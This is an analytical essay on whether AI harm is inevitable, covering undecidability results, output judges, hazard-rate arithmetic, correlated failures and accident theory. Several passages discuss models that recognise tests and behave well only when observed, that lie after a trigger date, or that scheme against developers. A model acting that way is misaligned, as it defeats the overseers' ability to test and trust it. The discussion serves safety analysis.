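The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, but the paper's claim is narrower. In an earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle, but the published version says this only about "total containment". It adds that approximate methods may work, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds an AI as capable as people across many fields.

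A checker can err by clearing a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one, and the theorem shows only that no checker can avoid both errors for all programs. A checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless never clears a harmful program. It would block the program built on Goldbach's conjecture, even though that program is probably harmless. The theorem therefore allows complete safety if some harmless programs are blocked, but it doesn't show how many of those would be useful.

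### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that engineers need to judge only the program they are about to run, which they may have written to be easy to check, rather than arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, concedes the same point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that Alfonseca and his co-authors prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

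Some writers overlook this limit. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false for a program that adds up a column of numbers, and for most programs people use.

Alfonseca and his co-authors accept that formal verification, mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as train scheduling. But they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change must take in the state of the world and be able to run any program, so the restrictions would make it useless. CSER answers that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program step by step, but people choose the calculations that help with what they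 are doing.

CSER has the stronger argument, because being able to run any program is different from running programs at random. Today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs, so the worry has some basis. But their operators can give each program a time limit and keep it away from anything valuable without predicting what it will do.

Particular cases can still be very hard. Alfonseca and his co-authors illustrate this with "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state program that eventually stops runs longer than the record holder. Settling this particular case of an undecidable problem took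 decades, even though the programs were far simpler than any AI system.

Turing's theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A large enough computer could in principle determine which. Melo and his co-authors reply that the second computer would have to be much larger than the first, and that checking the second would take a third, larger still. For real machines, the check is therefore logically possible but can require overwhelming computing resources.

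### Systems built to stop

Melo and his co-authors agree that nobody can test whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a stated standard. They propose building systems that can be tested for this, starting with systems that always halt.

A basic neural network is already guaranteed to finish, because it turns an input into an output through a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could try all 2^*L* possible inputs and examine every output. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. Even short messages allow too many possible inputs to check. For example, "Please get the second payment back" has 34 characters. At 8 bits a character, there are 2^272 possible messages of that length, about 8 × 10^81, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable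 universe.

They suggest filtering the output instead. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge rejects payments above £100, no such payment will leave the billing agent's account, whatever the network computes. This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network. The judge takes extra time to run, and the defaults may make the system less accurate.

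Agents create a further difficulty because they work in loops. A network that always finishes one step may, as part of an agent, go on taking steps forever. The judge also looks at one output at a time, so it would approve fifty payments of £99. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole run, either a counter that forces the agent into a final state or an objective of the form

*U* = *R* − *C*(*t*),

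where *R* is the reward for the result and *C*(*t*) is a cost that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward.

Such a limit can greatly reduce an agent's capability. Suppose recovering the £84 is worth 84 to the billing agent, and the penalty starts at 1 and doubles every hour. After seven hours the penalty is 128, more than the refund is worth, so the agent should already have stopped. But in the original example the provider took two days to reply. A penalty that rose more slowly would let the agent wait, but it would also let a faulty agent run for longer. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that penalising an agent in this way "would effectively reduce its capabilities in the time-domain". Unlike a counter outside the network, a penalty also works only if training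 has given the agent the intended objective, which the experiments on goal misgeneralisation give reason to doubt.

Only part of this proposal applies to today's large networks. Operators already cut language models off after a fixed number of steps, so making them halt is easy, but proving that they behave well is much harder. CSER mentions a formally verified operating system. The best-known example, the seL4 kernel, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, which people wrote with the proof in mind. A large language model has billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and there is no agreed specification of what it should do. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and leave language models to future work. They note that companies already use filters resembling their judge, such as Constitutional Classifiers, but these filters are also trained systems and come without a proof.

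A system that always halts can still do harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues say that halting does not make a system aligned and only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned. For now, engineers can prove narrow facts about the ordinary software around a network, such as its spending limit, more easily than they can prove anything about the network. The £100 judge would not stop the agent disputing a legitimate charge, because that involves no payment above £100. A judge that caught every harmful action would need a complete definition of harm.

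### Can anyone write down what harm is?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can give such a definition. The previous section dealt with objectives that leave something out. Young's claim is that every specification of harm must leave something out, however much work goes into it. The paper defines:

- *D*, the domain of possible states, and *C*, the two classifications "harmful" and "not harmful";
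- *R*, the rules that assign a classification to each state;
- *I*, the information that the specification contains;
- *O*, the ground truth, which gives the correct classification of each state.

*H*(*O*) is the entropy of the ground truth, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. *I*(*O*; *I*) is the mutual information between the ground truth and the specification, or how much knowing the specification reduces uncertainty about what is harmful. Young's theorem says that if the ground truth is external to the specification, then

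*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*).

Some uncertainty about harm would then always remain. The proof is a short sketch. Because *O* is external, it contains information that *I* lacks. A perfect specification would contradict this by determining *O* completely.

The sketch assumes what it needs to prove. A thing can be external to a description and still be described completely. If a coin lies heads up in a locked box, a note with the word "heads" on it fully describes which way up the coin is, although the coin is not in the note. In standard information theory, *I*(*O*; *I*) can equal *H*(*O*) but cannot exceed it, and Young uses this weaker inequality, with "≤", when proposing how to test the theorem.

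The claim is more convincing as an observation about human values. Young imagines a machine that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries while minimising harm. People disagree about which choice minimises harm, and more data about the patients would not settle the disagreement. A question like this may have no single correct answer for a specification to capture.

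Even if the inequality holds, it says little about how much harm occurs. Young proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *I*) / *H*(*O*) as a measure of safety and calls a system with a lower ratio more dangerous. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments, of which 100 would be harmful, so that *H*(*O*) is 0.47 bits. Four rules for blocking payments give these results:

| Rule | Harmful payments made | Harmless payments blocked | Young's ratio |
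|---|---|---|---|
| Block exactly the harmful ones | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Block 200, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Block everything | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Block nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking every payment and blocking none both score zero, because neither rule separates harmful payments from harmless ones. Yet blocking every payment stops all the harmful ones, while blocking none lets them all through. A cautious rule can therefore leave a large gap in the specification without allowing harmful payments. Caution has limits, since refusing to act can also do harm, as in the case of the injured patients. Young recommends building systems that can operate safely with incomplete specifications, which would be pointless if incompleteness made harm certain.

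### Tests and untested conditions

Developers can test a system without a proof or a complete definition of harm. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests can never show a language model to be safe. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. The date has now passed, but the same argument can be made with a later date or a condition that has not yet arisen. For example, no model has controlled a country's infrastructure, so no test has shown how one would behave if it did.

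The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they do not. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that emeralds examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Everyone expects green, but it is hard to say what justifies this. Appealing to simplicity is not enough by itself, because in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the complicated definition. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) claims to solve the puzzle by defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what people can measure directly.

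Arvan is right that no finite set of tests logically rules out later misbehaviour. But tests can't rule out later failure in bridges or medicines either, or later dishonesty in the office manager, who may have been honest for twenty years only because she never had the chance to steal enough money. If this limit on testing made safety impossible, nothing would be safe. Arvan suggests controlling AI as societies control people, through policing, the military and social incentives. The evidence that these methods work also comes from a finite number of past cases, so his argument counts against his remedy too.

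His argument is stronger for AI than for emeralds because an emerald does not react to being examined. Arvan points out that language models can recognise tests and give the answers that testers want. Training could therefore realistically produce a model that behaves well only when observed, whereas it is not realistic to expect emeralds to change colour on a fixed date. The CoinRun agent showed a less sinister version of the problem when it seemed to pursue the coin until the researchers moved it.

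We cannot tell how likely such a rule is just from knowing that it is possible. Arvan writes that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results, and that infinitely many aligned goals do too. Counting these goals gives no probability unless we first decide how much weight each deserves. In a debate about whether trained models would secretly scheme against their developers, Belrose argued that such counting arguments fail if one rejects the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal weight. The CoinRun experiments showed that training does not give every goal an equal chance.

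A model that lies only after a certain date needs some way of telling the date, so testers can give it a false one or withhold the information. A condition such as gaining power is harder to fake. Researchers can also look inside the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that studying a network's internal mechanisms could provide the understanding of the whole system that safety requires. Arvan correctly replies that these studies also rest on a limited set of observations, but evidence can make a hypothesis much less likely without ruling it out.

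### From "unproved" to "harmful"

Debates about these results often run together three different statements:

- Nobody can prove safety in general, because no single method works for every program.
- Nobody can prove that this particular system is safe.
- This particular system will cause harm.

Alfonseca and his co-authors prove that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Their result does not rule out a proof for a particular system, and a program that prints one line and stops is easy to prove safe. Nobody has proved that the large networks inside today's agents are safe in any broad sense, because the networks are so large and lack a specification, though better methods might change that. Arvan and Young go further and claim that such a proof will never exist for these systems, but Young's theorem assumes its conclusion, and Arvan requires a degree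 of certainty that nothing tested by experience could meet.

None of the arguments shows that a system will cause harm. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's related work that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, unpredictable behaviour need not be harmful. For example, nobody can currently prove the safety of a program that does harm only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, but if the conjecture is true, the program could run forever without hurting anyone.

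Rice's theorem counts against the argument that harm is inevitable because no algorithm can decide whether any given program will do harm. The theorem applies only to questions that have different answers for different programs. If every program did harm, a checker that always answered "harmful" would always be right, and the question would be decidable. So the question can be undecidable only if some programs are harmless.

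Arvan's argument cannot establish harm either, because an honest model could produce the same test results as a model waiting to lie. To show that a system that has not been proved safe will cause harm, we would need figures that computability theory does not provide: how often such systems fail, and whether that rate falls as people learn from the failures.

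## Do small chances of failure add up to a certainty?

In the second sense of "inevitable", harm is certain given enough time. On this view, even an agent that rarely fails will eventually fail if it acts often enough, and a short calculation appears to prove it.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Let *p* be the chance that one action causes serious harm, and suppose that the outcome of each action is independent of the rest. An action passes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* actions in a row pass safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

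1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% after 1,000 actions, about 63% after a million and 99.3% after five million. A million actions produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some runs of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none. A billing agent that takes 100 actions a day would need 27 years to reach a million, but 10,000 firms each using one such agent would together reach it in a day.

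A developer who tested this agent on 1,000 actions would have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets for language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They also drop the assumption that every request is equally dangerous. If each request has its own chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one failure becomes

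1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

More use can still push this towards 100%, but now the result depends on what happens to the individual chances as time goes on.

### Hellman and nuclear war

People have made the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, later worked out the mathematics behind the argument.

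*On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (Hellman, 1985) describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and is then shot. The player is sure to die, and Hellman argues that Russian roulette ends the same way but takes longer. Someone who spins the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet before each pull dies within *n* pulls with probability 1 − (5/6)^*n*, which is 97.4% for 20 pulls. *Nuclear War*, a popular version of the argument, uses a revolver with 600 chambers. The player lives a hundred times as long on average, but still dies in the end. Hellman compares every crisis, small war and computer fault that might set off a nuclear exchange to one pull of the trigger. He treats global war as a state that the world can enter but never leave, and concludes that a third world war is certain as long as its probability stays above zero.

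Hellman's argument, like the one about AI, rests on human error. He later quoted the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara, who said that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". As a remedy, Hellman proposed building a world in which nobody would consider war at all.

Hellman also wrote that it makes no difference whether the probability "varies with time". This is a mistake, and people who argue that AI will inevitably do harm often make it too. The Strategist cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it by 20% each year, the yearly chances are 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on. They never reach zero, but they add up to only 5% for all time.

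One reason to expect such changes, according to the Strategist's article, is that events, unlike coin tosses, can affect one another. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made nuclear war less likely in 1963 because it frightened both sides. Events can also raise the risk. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk to Russian roulette and estimated that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it.

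Years without a disaster are weak evidence of whether the risk is rising or falling. Hellman compared 66 years without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all landed tails, which make the chance of heads hard to estimate. Even if the risk had been the same every year, those 66 years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 4.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How fast must the risk fall?

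The hazard rate is the chance of a harmful failure in the next period, given that none has happened yet. If the hazards in successive periods are *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, the chance of never failing is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…

Provided that each hazard is below one, this product stays above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number.

One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − *h* is never more than e^(−*h*). The chance of surviving is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, and this bound shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, suppose the sum is finite. Then there is a period from which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of failing at some point from then on is at most that sum, so a system that reaches that period has a better than even chance of never failing. It has some chance of reaching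 it because only finitely many periods come before it and none of them makes failure certain.

The hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall towards zero, but too slowly. The chance of surviving *n* periods is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1),

because every number cancels except the first and the last. This goes to zero, so failure is certain. If the hazards are instead the squares of those fractions, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a similar cancellation gives (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which never drops below one half.

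| Periods survived | Hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4… | Hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16… | Constant hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.004% |

The system with a constant hazard starts out by far the safest, but over 1,000 periods it is the most likely to fail. The system in the middle column faces a high risk at first, but if it survives that period, it will probably never fail. Medical statisticians know this pattern and call the share who never suffer the event the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021). *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives an example in which the yearly odds improve so quickly that surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at a constant risk.

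Even in the left-hand column, failure is not logically necessary. A coin could in principle land tails forever, although the probability of this is zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the chance of never failing, against the hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as an infinitesimal, which is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction but greater than zero. The difference does not matter in practice, but it keeps the first two senses of "inevitable" distinct.

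No one runs a system forever. If the chance of failure is a constant one in 10,000 a year, failure is certain eventually, but Hellman (2012) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* that the chance over a century is only about 1%. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is about 63%. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI agent needs to know which yearly chance is closer to the truth much more than whether the agent would be certain to fail if it ran forever.

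### What learning, repair and regulation would have to do

The hazard in a given year is roughly the chance of serious harm per action multiplied by the number of actions. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and the use of agents doubles every year. Engineers would then have to halve the chance of serious harm per action every year just to keep the hazard at 1%. To match Garwin's figures, they would have to cut that chance by 60% every year, making each action about 10,000 times safer after ten years. They would have to keep reducing it after that, although they could slow down once use stopped growing.

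A hazard rate is the chance that a system that has not yet done serious harm will do so, and lessons from its first disaster come too late to lower that chance. People would have to learn from tests, near misses and minor accidents, and share what they learned between companies. This works well for flaws that first show up in small ways. If a billing agent sometimes disputes legitimate charges, somebody will probably notice while the sums are small. But people would get no such warning of a flaw that appears only when an agent controls something valuable.

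Developers often release new models, and customers connect them to more accounts and machines, which brings in new flaws and new ways for old ones to do damage. People therefore can't count on running out of flaws to fix, as they eventually would if an agent had a fixed set and they removed each one the first time it appeared. The hazards would have a finite sum only if repairs permanently outpaced the new risks.

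The hazard must also have no minimum above zero. Suppose engineers perfect an agent, but a tired administrator still gives it the wrong permissions once in 100,000 installations, and one in 1,000 of those mistakes ends in serious harm. The remaining risk is one in 100 million per installation, which is tiny but does not shrink. Better training for the administrator would not reduce it to zero, and a human reviewer who misses a fixed share of mistakes would lower it only by a fixed factor. People could remove the risk only by changing the system so that the mistake could no longer cause serious harm, for example by making the dangerous permission unavailable.

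Regulation can help prevent an accident from becoming certain if it rules out whole classes of dangerous deployment. A law that halves the hazard only once would double the average wait for an accident but still make one certain in the long run. Regulators would need to keep tightening the rules as use grew, and future governments would have to leave those rules in place. The hazard may even rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI-driven growth steadily increases the yearly chance of human extinction unless somebody acts to reduce it.

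It is hard to tell from experience whether hazards are falling. Suppose 1,000 firms deploy agents. Half are careful and have a 1% chance each of a serious accident every year, while the careless half have a 50% chance. In the first year, 25.5% of the firms have an accident. After ten years almost every careless firm has had one, so the firms without an accident are nearly all careful, and only about 1% of them have one in the following year. That rate is 96% lower than in the first year, even though no firm has become more careful.

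The same problem has affected research on AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. He later decided that this chance falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that the curve behind this conclusion cannot support it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of failing per minute, can produce the same curve. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data, which give more information. The results did not clearly favour a falling chance of failure for any model, and for five models in an older set of runs they counted against it. These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and they concern failing at a task, which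 usually hurts nobody.

### One flaw in many copies

If 1,000 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. If instead all 1,000 run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that will make every copy fail, the chance that at least one fails is only 1%, but all 1,000 would fail together. The average number of failures is ten either way.

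A shared flaw therefore makes it less likely that at least one agent will fail, but more likely that they all will. A million agents make some serious harm nearly certain if their failures are largely independent, and make simultaneous failure a realistic prospect if their failures share a cause. People sometimes use the number of copies to support both claims at once, even though the claims rest on different assumptions. The same reasoning applies to a single agent acting a million times. If it fails only because of a flaw that it has a 50% chance of having, the chance of harm never exceeds 50%, however long it runs.

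Simultaneous failures can be worse than scattered ones, depending on what the systems do. If 1,000 billing agents each lose £500, the total loss is £500,000 whether the failures happen on one day or over several years. But if each agent runs payments for a different bank, customers of a bank whose agent fails can normally use another bank, unless all the agents fail at once.

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents built on one model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would have. The agents were unusually likely to all be right or all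 be wrong.

Buying AI models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which may affect these figures. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

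These studies measure wrong answers, and nobody can convert them directly into a probability that thousands of agents will do serious damage together. They do count against a common safety calculation, which multiplies agents' error rates as if their mistakes were independent. If two agents each miss 1% of dangerous actions and one checks the other's work, this calculation gives a combined miss rate of one in 10,000. If both have the same blind spot, the true figure could be close to one in 100. However, the developer can repair a shared flaw in every copy with a single update, provided that somebody finds it before it causes the damage.

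### Why small harms do not predict a catastrophe

The repeated-risk formula does not justify reading the constant reports of agents' minor mistakes as signs of something worse. If *p* is the chance of a wrong refund request, the formula gives the chance of at least one wrong refund request, not the chance of a power cut.

Hellman reports that the United States had 3,703 low-level false alerts of nuclear attack in 1979 and the first half of 1980, none of which led to war. If each alert had the same independent chance of starting a war, this record would be compatible with any chance from zero to about one in 1,200. We can't tell which figure is right from the number of alerts alone. Hellman also reports that one alert lasted six minutes before anyone found the error, and that some submarine missiles arrive in less than ten minutes. These details are more informative because they show how a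 false alert could turn into a war and how much time people had to prevent it.

Frequent small harms are evidence about the risk of a catastrophe when both have the same cause and only luck or an unreliable safeguard keeps the harm small. If an agent often deletes the wrong file, and a nightly backup has restored it every time so far, then the chance of a serious loss depends on how often the backup fails. Some disasters also result from several minor faults interacting, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued. But a company that gets 500 complaints about its agent's spelling learns almost nothing from them about whether the agent could damage a hospital.

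Average behaviour can also make a system look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues used tests on at most 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands would be. Forecasts extrapolated from the tested requests as a whole underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for forecasts based on only the ten riskiest. Even the better method assumes that requests in real use resemble those tested. It would not help predict a catastrophe that required access or abilities no tested system had.

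### Can safety measures make the outcome worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if failure is certain, delaying it for as long as possible could be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she would still fall, but from a height that might kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

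The three philosophers apply this to AI systems that keep becoming more powerful. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which makes theirs an argument about catastrophe. It has four premises:

- A failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
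- People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people should not adopt such safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this argument as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not later become more dangerous.

They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. Holists object to judging a policy by the first failure alone, because people might learn from that failure, the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or worse disasters might be coming regardless.

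Cappelen and colleagues answer mainly with three observations. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, the power to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results. They think these problems also affect mitigation, although they accept that it can be valuable. They concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to climb and to break her fall.

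The holists' case is stronger than this suggests. Suppose that the damage from a failure equals the number of years since AI development began, so that a failure in year 10 does 10 units of damage. With a constant 10% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes in year 10 on average. A safety measure that halves this chance delays the first failure to year 20 on average, which doubles its expected damage. This effect worries Cappelen and his co-authors. But the measure looks harmful only if we count just the first failure. If development continues after each failure, the measure halves the expected damage over a century, from 505 units to about 253.

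It makes sense to stop counting there if the first failure ends the climb. A fall from four feet does end it, but an early AI disaster would have the same effect only if it persuaded people to halt or restrict development. Cappelen and his co-authors rely on something like this when they suggest that destroying a village might lead to better protection for a nearby town. But they also argue, against the holists who hope to learn from failure, that people learn too slowly to keep up. If so, it is hard to see why an early disaster would protect people from later ones.

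The premise that failure is certain is also weaker than it looks. The limit on human reliability supports it only if some risk of a disaster that kills 10,000 people remains every year and people keep running ever more powerful systems indefinitely. They could instead stop at a level of power where no failure would kill that many. Limits on an agent's access work this way, since they restrict its power instead of helping people run more powerful systems. Cappelen and his co-authors themselves write that nobody can be completely sure of an AI "Armageddon", because a superintelligent machine might ignore humanity. This does not strictly contradict their premise, since Armageddon is worse than 10,000 deaths, but the same doubt makes it harder to be sure of the smaller disaster.

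Showing that failure is not certain does not refute their argument, because a small chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. In the example above, a measure that delayed any failure to year 20 would double the damage, so by their count it would be worthwhile only if it gave at least an even chance of no failure. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never failing is exactly even. But if the damage from a failure rose each period, as 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit, the expected damage would still be infinite, because the periods would add at least half of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to the total. Optimists therefore need the hazard to fall faster than the possible damage grows, unless something limits how much damage a failure can do.

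## Are accidents unavoidable in complex systems run by fallible organisations?

Whether accidents become rarer depends on both the technology and the organisations that run it. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have argued about whether a well-run organisation can prevent disasters involving nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons. The pessimists share a premise with the argument about AI agents, which is that people design and run everything imperfectly.

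### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many warnings and safeguards people add. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. A newly installed light in the control room made it look as if the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water was escaping, but the instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much of it. The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do,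 and more than half of the core melted.

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. He concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can unexpectedly disrupt the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, interactions are linear, and a fault in the middle will not combine with one near the end. The other property is tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the last, with little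 slack and few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

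A system accident, in Perrow's sense, happens when several failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are the most prone to such accidents. A dam collapse can kill thousands, but it usually isn't a system accident, because only one component has failed and everyone can understand how.

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by adding spares and alarms. Perrow objected that each addition can fail too, and gives operators one more thing to understand, as the light at Three Mile Island did. A spare may also share a weakness with the part it backs up. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues reject much of Perrow's theory but agree with him about this. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first in each joint.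 The failure of one seal led the other to fail, and confidence in the spare had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

Perrow did not think better operators would solve the problem either, because operators of a complex and tightly coupled system face contradictory demands. Failures spread quickly, so somebody at the top who can see the whole plant needs to give immediate orders. But the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults, so they need freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once.

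Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he saw them as built into the system, but he considered them rare. He thought most accidents were preventable failures of single components. He did not count Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion or the gas leak at Bhopal in India as system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. The Bhopal leak killed at least 4,000 people. Perrow noted that the US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years with similar potential, but none coincided with the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind and a crowded neighbourhood without warning.

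He also wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become less so. His theory therefore supports the prediction that a system will eventually have serious accidents if it stays complex and tightly coupled, but it does not imply that every dangerous technology must stay that way.

### Organisations with good safety records

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. Nearly the entire crew changes about every 40 months. The researchers had expected this to be a weakness but concluded that it also kept people alert, because almost everyone was always learning one job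 and teaching another.

Carrier crews also had a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. The formal chain of command remained, but anyone on the flight deck, even the most junior sailor, had a duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger. Nobody punished a sailor who stopped operations and turned out to be wrong. Later work on such "high-reliability organisations" added air traffic control and other examples, and stressed attention to small failures and respect for expertise over rank.

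These organisations worked hard to achieve their safety records. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and his co-authors saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. Their study makes it hard to argue that complex, hazardous work must soon end in disaster. But it can't show that the practices they observed caused the good results, because they chose organisations with few accidents and did not check whether organisations with bad records did the same things.

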